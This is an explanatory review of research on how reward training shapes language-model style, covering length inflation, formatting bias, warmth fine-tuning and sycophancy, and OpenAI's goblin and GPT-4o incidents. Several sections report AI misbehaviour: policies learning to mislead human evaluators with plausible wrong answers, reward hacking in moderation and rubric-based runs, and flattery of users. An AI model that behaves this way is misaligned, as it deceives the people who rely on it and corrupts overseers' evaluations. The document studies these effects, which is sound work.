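The clearest result was on WebGPT. Rescaling the rewards cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the panel still preferred the shorter answers to the ordinary PPO answers 49% of the time. Removing about 100 of the 130 extra tokens therefore caused no loss of quality that the panel could detect. Any length bias in the panel would have favoured the longer answers, so this is fairly good evidence that most of the growth on WebGPT was length inflation.

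The changes worked less well on the other data sets. On Stack, rescaling and the larger KL coefficient barely changed the length. On RLCD, every change that worked did worse than ordinary PPO, winning only 41–44% of comparisons. The length penalty worked only on RLCD and dropping long answers worked only on WebGPT, because on the other data sets they stopped the reward from rising during training. No change to PPO brought answers back to their starting length.

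In the Gaussian model, tripling the KL coefficient should cut the growth in length to a third. On WebGPT the growth fell by more than that, from 130 tokens to 20, but on RLCD it rose from 35 to 38. The formula predicted the size of the shift poorly in these runs, perhaps because they stopped before reaching the optimum.

The preference labels only slightly favoured length. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched 55.7% of the labels in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. Yet when a reward model scored eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs through reward model training and found that on most of them the model never became confident either way. The longer answer had won in most of the pairs on which it did become confident, while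 the shorter answer had won in most of those it got confidently wrong. The model seems to have learned to rely on length from a minority of easy pairs.

They then balanced the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On Stack, this lowered the reward model's correlation with length from 0.55 to −0.09. PPO with the new reward model produced answers averaging 148 tokens, 55 fewer than the starting model's, and the panel preferred them to ordinary PPO answers 57% of the time. Since the PPO procedure had not changed, balancing the data must have caused the difference.

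Balancing worked less well elsewhere. On RLCD the correlation fell only to 0.62, and the resulting policy lost to one trained with ordinary PPO. On WebGPT the new reward model was right 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing.

Another method added preference pairs in which an answer to the question asked is preferred to an answer to a different question. It lowered RLCD's correlation with length from 0.67 to 0.43 without making the reward model less accurate, but the policy's answers grew to 112 tokens, compared with 94 under ordinary PPO. So lowering the correlation doesn't guarantee shorter answers after training.

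Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model for harmlessness. It scored longer answers slightly lower (a correlation of about −0.3), and PPO on those scores did not lengthen answers. Along with the Stack result, this supports their conclusion that the reward model was the main source of the growth in answer length. But the PPO settings also affected length. On WebGPT, training with the same reward model added either 20 or 130 tokens, depending on those settings.

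### How little biased data it takes

Every answer has a length, so length can't be removed from preference data. Bold type and lists are easier to control because many answers have none. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with 71,600 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a data set labelled by GPT-4, and removed the examples that contained the formatting under study. They then added a few pairs that were identical except that the preferred answer had the formatting. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs that also differed only in formatting.

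| Added pairs | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

If the percentages refer to the original 71,600 pairs, about 100 pairs were enough to produce a clear preference for lists. These pairs are unusually easy to learn from because the winner and loser differ only in formatting. In ordinary data they usually differ in other ways too, so the same number of pairs might have less effect.

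But ordinary data can produce the same bias with nothing added to it. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model without removing formatted answers, it preferred bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time.

They then used reward models like these to train policies. The biased reward models were trained with 1.4% to 2.1% added data, so the paper's headline figure of less than 1% applies to its reward model results and not to these policies. In the first experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best and worst, and these pairs were used for DPO training. Bold text and lists became more common whichever reward model was used. Reward models with a stronger preference for bold led to more bold text.

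Formatting also increased when the reward model had been trained on data without any formatting. Zhang and colleagues conclude that filtering the data is not enough to prevent the bias. But this reward model had almost no preference for lists, so lists may have become more common only because Llama's better answers tended to contain more of them, as in the earlier Gaussian example.

A second experiment started from a model that used less formatting. It compared ordinary DPO, which trains on one fixed batch of answers, with PPO and a repeated version of DPO, which keep scoring the policy's newest answers. Both produced more formatting than ordinary DPO. After its first round, on 20,000 prompts, repeated DPO produced about as much formatting as ordinary DPO did on 60,000. Generating and scoring new answers therefore seems to have mattered more than adding prompts. As the policy uses more lists,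 there are more of them for the reward model to reward.

### Answers that convince without being right

Readers can easily see that an answer is long or full of bullet points, but it is harder to notice that an answer seems more correct than it is. Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect on two tasks with known answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one, a Llama-2-7B policy answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it.

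The experiment used three rewards. Two were reward models for the reading task, one fitted to people's assessments of such arguments and the other to Chatbot Arena votes. The third rewarded a program for passing the two easiest of a problem's tests, of which there were 34 on average, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. The table shows how PPO changed the evaluators' judgements.

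| Reward | Answers that evaluators approved | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The last column covers only problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so easier problems can't explain the rise. Evaluators didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs.

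The trained policy still invented evidence for wrong answers, but more plausibly, and it contradicted itself less often. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made errors hard to find by reading the code. These programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding only true correctness. The policies became more accurate, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. On the reading task, people often found the explanations unconvincing and said they were unsure, because this reward did not encourage good explanations.

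This would be a clear case of a proxy effect, but the evidence is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). When they fixed these bugs for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims, though they don't dispute that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead people. The figures from Wen and colleagues may therefore show what a policy can learn from a badly flawed setup, but they are weak evidence about the usual effect of training on preferences.

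### Training with a GPT-5 judge

The policies in these experiments are old and small by current standards. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, with GRPO on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and chat. Their method, also called RLAR, uses an AI agent to pick a suitable scorer for each question, which may be an existing reward model or a program that checks the answer. They compared it with a GPT-5 judge, several reward models, and rewards they chose by hand for each task. The hand-chosen rewards were rule-based for mathematics and code but used reward models for chat and part of the translation score.

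| Reward | Average length, Llama-3.1-8B | Average length, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 153 | 1,064 |
| GPT-5 judge | 203 | 1,462 |
| RLAR | 142 | 986 |
| Hand-chosen for each task | 77 | 693 |
| Skywork reward model based on Llama | 147 | 845 |
| Skywork reward model based on Qwen | 134 | 1,192 |

Feng and colleagues report that models trained with the GPT-5 judge wrote answers 30% longer than those from models trained partly on rule-based rewards. By their own averages, however, the judge-trained models' answers were 43% longer than RLAR's for Llama and 48% longer for Qwen, and more than twice as long as those from models trained with the hand-chosen rewards. The 30% figure is closer to the increase in length over the starting models, which was 33% and 37%.

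The longer answers were often better than the starting model's. Qwen's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 32% to 92%, although part of the gain probably came from following the required answer format more closely. But the extra length was not necessary for correct answers. Across six mathematics and programming tests on each model, training with RLAR produced higher scores than training with the GPT-5 judge in ten of the twelve comparisons and tied in another, with answers about a third shorter.

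On chat, the policies trained with the GPT-5 judge scored higher, at 71 against 67 with Llama and 78 against 75 with Qwen. GPT-5 also awarded those scores, so any bias it has would affect both training and evaluation. The length figures are averages over every test, so they don't show whether chat answers grew more than answers on the other tests.

This result is still compatible with the finding by Lukassen and colleagues that recent judges penalise padding, provided that the judges penalise repetition but reward extra detail, which a policy can learn to supply.

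Only one of the two Skywork reward models lengthened answers, and only for Qwen, by 12%. The prompts asked for one answer format on GSM8K and another on a second mathematics set, but training with either Skywork model made Qwen use the second format for everything. Its GSM8K score fell to zero in both cases, as did that of a policy trained with a third reward model. The test gives no credit for a right answer in the wrong format, so it is hard to tell from these scores whether the policies had got worse at mathematics.

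Answers can also get longer when the reward depends only on the final result, as in the Dr. GRPO experiments. Some 2026 runs with GRPO add a length penalty to limit this growth.

### A reward that made answers shorter

Some rewards shorten answers. In the RLAR experiments, the hand-chosen rewards halved the length of Llama's answers. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger drop in models that Meta trained to decide whether posts and accounts broke its rules. The models had to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, but the basic reward depended only on whether the verdict was right. During training, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some had almost no content.

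Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the policy had learned to earn the reward without explaining anything. A reward for correct verdicts doesn't by itself favour short explanations, so something else must have shortened them. Short explanations may have led to the right verdict more often, or GRPO's division by length may have favoured short correct answers. The Meta team changed how the algorithm handled length to reduce that bias, but they don't isolate how much the bias contributed to the collapse. They also trained without a KL penalty to keep the policy close to its original way of explaining.

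The collapse made one measure of quality misleading. As explanations got shorter, automatic checks found fewer factual errors in them, largely because a short explanation contains fewer statements that could be wrong. According to Liu and colleagues, the policy had no better grasp of the facts and increasingly wrote justifications to fit the verdict instead of working from the post. Counting errors without adjusting for how much an answer says can therefore favour short answers, just as a biased judge can favour long ones.

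To restore the explanations, the researchers added a reward for staying within a target range of lengths, then a second based on a rubric, a list of points the reasoning should get right. They measured the verdicts with the F1 score, which combines the share of violations the model catches with the share of its accusations that are correct.

| Reward | F1, Qwen3-8B | F1, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
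| Correct verdict and format | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| The same, plus target length | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| The same, plus target length and rubric | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Rewarding length alone did not improve the first model's score but may have improved the second's. Adding the rubric produced the highest score for both. The confidence intervals extend about 0.1 either side of each score, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The larger gains came when the reward also depended on the explanation's content.

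## Training experiments with style as the target

In those experiments, researchers rewarded quality or correctness, and style changed as a side effect. Other researchers set out to change a model's style and measured what else changed. Some asked for the style in a prompt, some fine-tuned a model on examples of it, and a few rewarded it during reinforcement learning.

Only reinforcement learning directly tests what a reward does. Prompting and fine-tuning can show that two traits are linked in a model, which makes it plausible that rewarding one would also change the other, but they can't show how large that change would be.

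### Asking for a style in the prompt

In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested 12 styles that researchers often request from chatbots: concise, expert, helpful, empathetic, friendly, detailed, engaging, curious, polite, impartial, outgoing and efficient. They took the opening messages of 200 conversations, half about tasks and half everyday chat. GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct replied to each message with and without a one-line request for a style. Qwen3-8B then judged which reply showed each style more strongly, so a 50% win rate means the request made no difference.

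When the researchers asked for a concise reply, the judge found it more expert than the neutral one only 25.6% of the time and more helpful only 23.2%. Some effects were asymmetric. Asking for expertise made replies seem more efficient (66.0%), but asking for efficiency made them seem less expert. Asking for impartiality made replies seem less empathetic (40.1%), while asking for empathy made them seem slightly more impartial (57.6%).

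The concise replies were shorter, so length bias in the judge could also explain the result. Cho and colleagues note that longer replies generally scored higher on social features such as friendliness and empathy.

They tried two remedies on five pairs of styles. One was to ask the model for both styles. The other was activation steering, which adds to the model's internal activations a direction that separates answers with the weakened feature from answers without it. The table gives percentage win rates against neutral replies.

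| Requested style / weakened feature | Requested style: alone | Both requested | Steering | Weakened feature: alone | Both requested | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise / expert | 81.2 | 48.2 | 36.7 | 28.1 | 70.9 | 66.0 |
| Efficient / helpful | 53.2 | 39.4 | 31.5 | 29.1 | 94.5 | 94.1 |
| Curious / empathetic | 82.2 | 93.4 | 94.0 | 43.8 | 87.8 | 82.0 |
| Engaging / impartial | 98.2 | 99.0 | 94.8 | 30.4 | 48.4 | 47.4 |
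| Polite / efficient | 69.7 | 98.3 | 95.9 | 44.0 | 64.1 | 45.9 |

The remedies worked fairly well for curiosity and politeness but failed for concision. Asking for a concise and expert reply gave almost the same two win rates as asking for an expert reply alone (47.9% and 70.9%), so adding "concise" had no measurable effect.

The effect of a requested tone also depends on the model. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain system prompt with one that told the model to talk like the user's closest friend. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 73.2% to 62.0% on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, and from 91.5% to 84.6% on school mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B's TriviaQA score rose slightly, and its mathematics score rose from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the longer prompt helped it organise its work. But its score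 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 55.0% to 42.6%. The TriviaQA scores require an exact match, so a correct answer phrased warmly can count as wrong.

### Fine-tuning for warmth

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers, without using a reward. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, started with 1,617 real conversations between users and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. They instructed GPT-4o to make each reply sound warmer while preserving its meaning and facts, then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o.

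The researchers checked that the models had become warmer using a score that compares how likely a text is after phrases such as "My friend said" with how likely it is after phrases such as "The stranger said". Human ratings were consistent with the score. The researchers then compared each original model with its version after two passes through the training data.

The warm models' error rate was higher by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), 5.4 on prompts about disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. None of these averages reaches the rise of 10 to 30 points given in the abstract, so that range must describe particular models or conditions. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary page of the same title (2026), most models say that coughing does not prevent a heart attack, but a warmer one might begin by calling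 it "an interesting response".

Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks to the questions, and sometimes a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
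| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness made no clear difference. The warm models already made about 7 points more errors when the user stated no belief, so sycophancy accounts for roughly 4 points of the 11-point gap for false beliefs.

The warm models mostly kept their general ability, scoring about as well as before on school mathematics and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, although Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877. Longer answers tended to contain fewer errors, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect of warmth on errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

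Ibrahim and colleagues found similar but smaller and less consistent losses when they put the warmth instructions in a system prompt instead.

### Whether warmth caused the errors

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever style it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran a control. They trained three of the models (Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o) on the same replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Fine-tuning on these conversations was therefore not enough to cause the errors, at least in the larger models.

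However, a cold style isn't a neutral control. Training on it may have taught the models to correct people more bluntly, which could have hidden some damage from the fine-tuning. For GPT-4o, the cold fine-tuning also used a lower learning rate than the warm fine-tuning.

Shi and colleagues added a control with no change of tone. They fine-tuned three models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on 15,870 conversations from the same public source, using either the original replies (the control) or warm rewrites. The table gives averages over the three models, in per cent except in the last row.

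| Test | Before fine-tuning | Original replies | Warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76 | 69 | 71 |
| TriviaQA | 56 | 49 | 50 |
| MedQA | 64 | 59 | 59 |
| Belief honesty (MASK) | 50 | 46 | 55 |
| Empathy in counselling replies, out of 5 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |

Training on the ordinary replies reduced factual scores as much as training on the warm ones, even though the warm models were far more empathetic. For these models, most of the loss apparently came from training on the conversations rather than from the tone.

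Both sets of results could be right. Shi and colleagues' models were small and went through about five times as many conversations, at twice the learning rate, so fine-tuning had more chance to damage them generally. They also tested TruthfulQA and MedQA with multiple-choice questions, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues let the models answer freely. Warm models in the earlier experiment mostly did well on multiple choice too. Warmth may mainly affect how a model words a correction, which multiple-choice questions don't measure.

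Shi and colleagues' results also don't settle whether fine-tuning makes models more sycophantic. Before any fine-tuning, the models already sided with the user about 94–96% of the time on the sycophancy test, which left little room for an increase.

In another experiment, GPT-4o answered 4,803 questions similar to those in the tests, either warmly throughout or in a tone suited to the subject, such as firm for a mistaken user. Uniform warmth changed the three factual scores by at most 3 points, but belief honesty, which measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, fell by 9 to 23 points in all three models. With a varied tone, it fell by less in two models and rose by 20 points in the third. Uniform warmth therefore seems to have reduced belief honesty here, unless GPT-4o's warm answers were themselves less honest.

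### Whether the examples already contained the trait

That possibility also applies to the warmth study. Under the rewriting instructions in its preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o had to leave every fact unchanged but also validate the user's feelings and offer reassurance. A rewritten reply could keep all its facts and still correct a mistaken user less clearly. The fine-tuned model would then only be imitating its examples, and the result would provide little evidence about any existing link between warmth and error.

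Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 randomly chosen rewrites with the originals. A sample of that size would catch a common problem but could miss a rare one. If 2% of the rewrites (about 73) had weakened a correction, there is a 36% chance that the sample would have included none of them. Even a small number of examples can affect training, as when roughly 100 pairs taught a reward model to prefer lists.

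Fine-tuning on accurate examples can also teach a model to confirm errors. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned models on conversations in which the user always proposed a correct solution and the assistant praised the user before solving the problem. In one comparison using wrong solutions, the trained model confirmed them 26 points more often under the system prompt used in training than under other prompts. No training example had endorsed an error, but the examples were as consistent with always praising the user as with praising the user only when they were right. Warm training conversations could leave the same ambiguity if few of them include a kind but firm correction.

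Imitation of ChatGPT's original mistakes is an unlikely explanation, since the cold control models learned from the same replies. The cause could still be something that only the warm rewrites introduced. Rewriting the warm replies back into a neutral tone, as in the RATE method, would provide a closer control.

### How far a trained style spreads

Zhao and colleagues also measured how often a habit learned under one system prompt appears under others. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviours, including concise reasoning, sycophancy and mentioning goblins (inspired by a case at OpenAI). They used 15 system prompts for each behaviour, which produced 120 trained models.

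The measure for each model was its rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. A large difference means the behaviour appeared mainly under the training prompt. Mentions of goblins learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts, while those learned under some unusual personas mostly did not.

A model's default persona is the assistant it plays without special instructions. The further the training prompt's internal representation was from that persona's before training, the more the trained behaviour stayed confined to that prompt, with correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Zhao and colleagues propose that this happens because all personas share the default one, so changing it changes the rest.

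An intervention supports their explanation. They first trained a playful persona to respond to ordinary web text as the default persona would. When they then taught it sycophancy, the gap between the training prompt and other prompts was 5.6 points, compared with 26.0 without the earlier training. A style taught under a distinctive persona may stay confined to that persona in one model but spread to other prompts in another with a different training history. These experiments used fine-tuning, so they show that a learned style can spread but not how readily a reward would produce it.

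### Rewarding a style

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on a score for doing the task plus a bonus for style:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + 0.5\,b$$

A second judge set $b$ to 1 if the answer had a chosen feature and to 0 if it didn't. The features were particular words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. The researchers meant the bonus to imitate a flaw in a judge, but a developer who deliberately rewarded a style would use the same arithmetic.

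They tried each feature on instruction following and on health questions. The policy learned to collect the bonus in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were blessings in instruction following and the fixed format in health answers, perhaps because the starting model rarely produced them. In the exact solution for a KL-penalised reward, with $\beta=1$ and no link between the feature and the task, a bonus of 0.5 raises a common feature's share of answers from 20% to 29%, but a rare feature's share from 1% to only 1.6%.

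In the six successful runs, the policy began exploiting the bonus between steps 68 and 478. It started sooner when answers with the feature also tended to do the task well early in training, as the covariance formula from the Gaussian model implies.

The policies then took tests of the skill they had trained on.

| Training | Instruction following | Health |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Task reward only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
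| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for a fixed format | 27.3 | – |
| Bonus for blessings | – | 43.2 |

All the policies that exploited a bonus did worse than the one trained on the task reward alone, and four of the six did worse than the starting model. Training with a bonus for blessings produced almost none of the improvement that training on the task reward alone did, even though a policy could in principle have earned the bonus and kept its task score by adding a blessing to the same health answer. These results bear directly on reward optimisation, but they come from one small model with a single run for each combination, and the rewarded features had little to do with what a developer would want from a persona.

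A feature can also spread without being rewarded directly, because it appears in outputs that score well. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a model that learned to write code with helper functions, which scored well at first. By the sixth training step, its code was so elaborate that the function names no longer matched the ones its tools required. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that in counselling conversations, one pattern can spread to most responses under a general preference reward. For instance, a question with several parts may be harmless once but not when it appears in reply after reply. Both are observations from training runs, and neither reward targeted style.

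Rewards for empathy are closer to what a developer might use. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in conversations with simulated users whose emotion scores rose or fell after each reply. The reward was the final score divided by 100. With PPO and a written thinking step before each reply, the model's average score on emotional-support conversations rose from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100. Its score in everyday chat also rose, from 37.8 to 62.1, so the change extended beyond the training topics. By default, DeepSeek-V3 simulated the users in both training and testing, so some of the gain may reflect habits that suited that simulator. Without the thinking step, the models tended to settle on stock phrases such as "I'm here for you".

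RLVER, which rewards a model for empathy, largely preserved ability in mathematics and programming. But the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm also kept most of their general ability while making more factual errors, so we can't tell from mathematics and programming tests whether rewarding empathy makes a model less truthful.

Shi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, but they did test its factual recall and honesty afterwards. During training, a judge scored how well the model understood the user's feelings, how warmly it expressed itself and whether it met the user's needs. The reward used the harmonic mean of the three scores, which stays low if any one of them is low. It also included a penalty for very long replies and a smaller term for general quality, including accuracy as the judge assessed it.

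After 500 steps of GRPO, the empathy score on counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. The TriviaQA score fell from 35% to 29%, belief honesty fell from 26% to 20%, and most other scores hardly moved. The TriviaQA fall is about twice its standard error on 500 questions, but the honesty test had only 125 questions, so its six-point fall could easily be chance. The experiment also lacks the kind of control Shi and colleagues called for in fine-tuning. A second run with the same prompts and settings but a reward unrelated to empathy would help show whether the empathy reward or the training itself caused the loss.

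## Reports from deployed systems

OpenAI used to offer ChatGPT users a "Nerdy" personality. It used a system prompt to make the model a playful and enthusiastic mentor, and trained its models with a reward that encouraged this style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the reward also encouraged metaphors about goblins, which then appeared in answers to people who had never chosen the personality.

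### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI first clearly saw ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find the increases especially alarming at the time.

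Both words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". These figures imply that the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with the Nerdy personality as without it. The personality's system prompt may explain part of the difference, because it included instructions to use language playfully and to enjoy the strangeness of the world.

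OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures, and did so in 76.2% of the data sets in the audit.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of data sets, but 76.2% requires at least 21 (16 out of 21). If the data sets were independent and the reward had no tendency either way, it would favour the creatures in 16 or more out of 21 only about 1.3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although OpenAI also doesn't say how many reward signals it compared before this one stood out.

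The audit doesn't show that the reward favoured the word "goblin" itself. Outputs that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. Like the list items in the Gaussian model, goblins could have become more common even if the reward gave them no weight of their own. Replacing each goblin with an equally playful image and scoring the outputs again could settle the question. The answer would affect how to fix the problem, because a general reward for whimsy could go on to produce some other verbal habit.

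OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The absolute increase without the prompt must have been much smaller if goblins were as rare there as in ChatGPT's ordinary traffic. But ordinary traffic makes up most of ChatGPT's output. If mentions doubled everywhere, a third of the additional mentions would appear in responses outside the Nerdy personality.

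This result may be compatible with the goblin experiments by Zhao and colleagues, although it seems to conflict with their finding that habits learned under some unusual personas mostly stayed confined to those personas. They measured the difference in rates between prompts. When a habit is 78 times as common under one prompt as under another, that difference is almost as large as the higher rate, so the habit would look confined even while it was spreading.

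OpenAI thinks that recycled training data then made the habit stronger. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often as training goes on. Developers use some of its outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a model trained on them becomes more likely to mention goblins even without the original reward. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

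In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions of creatures fell. It also removed the reward from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did when GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses were excluded, although OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with that personality. OpenAI also instructed Codex not to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

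OpenAI gives only relative figures, with no margin of error. A rise of 175% could mean going from 1 goblin mention per 100,000 answers to 2.75, or from 1 per 1,000 to 2.75. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward came from a trained reward model or from an LLM judge with written instructions, how much weight the reward had, or whether training included a KL penalty. It also reports no comparison run without the reward, so some other change during training could have increased mentions under both prompts. The audit still makes the Nerdy reward the most likely cause.

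### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because of a change in tone. It had released the update in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

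In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had meant to make the default personality feel more intuitive but had focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, and added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

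An invented example shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail in combination. Suppose that a flattering answer scores 1 point less than a plain one under the primary reward, and that each of three changes to training reduces this gap by 0.4 points. With any two of the changes, flattery still scores 0.2 points less, but with all three it scores 0.2 points more. At $\beta=0.1$, the exact solution from the theory divides the ratio of flattering to plain answers by about seven with two changes and multiplies it by about seven with all three.

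Before release, the new model did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small share of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about changes in its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks included no evaluation for sycophancy. The company trusted the users' response over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

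The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so the test relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model that has learnt to flatter will score well on both the reward and the test. Singhal and colleagues had warned of the same problem with length.

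The update almost certainly caused the sycophancy, because the behaviour arrived with it and OpenAI restored more balanced answers by removing it. The evidence for which part of the update was responsible is much weaker. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and publishes no sycophancy rates, reward weights or results from training without the feedback signal. It also says that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence that memory does so generally.

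OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days with a faulty update affected many conversations.

### A model tuned for Chatbot Arena

Also in April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. Its launch announcement, which Willison quotes, included a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena for "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it wasn't the one Meta had released.

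The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the battles Arena published show longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users found the released model lacked this expressive style. The released model ranked 32nd when Arena added it.

Arena's correction for length and formatting moved the experimental version only from second to fifth. If the 32nd place comes from the uncorrected ranking, as the second place does, length and formatting account for only a small part of the gap between the two versions. Emojis and a cheerful tone may account for more, since the experimental version also fell when Arena controlled for those. The rest could come from unmeasured aspects of style or from real differences in how useful the answers were. The ranks also exaggerate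 the gap, because the differences in score between models were often marginal, according to The Decoder.

Arena's organisers released more than 2,000 battles for public review. In a statement that Willison quotes, they wrote that Meta's interpretation of their policy didn't match what they expected, and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised for human preference. They also said they were changing their rules. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said on a podcast that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that could be near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning (quoted in Willison, 2025).

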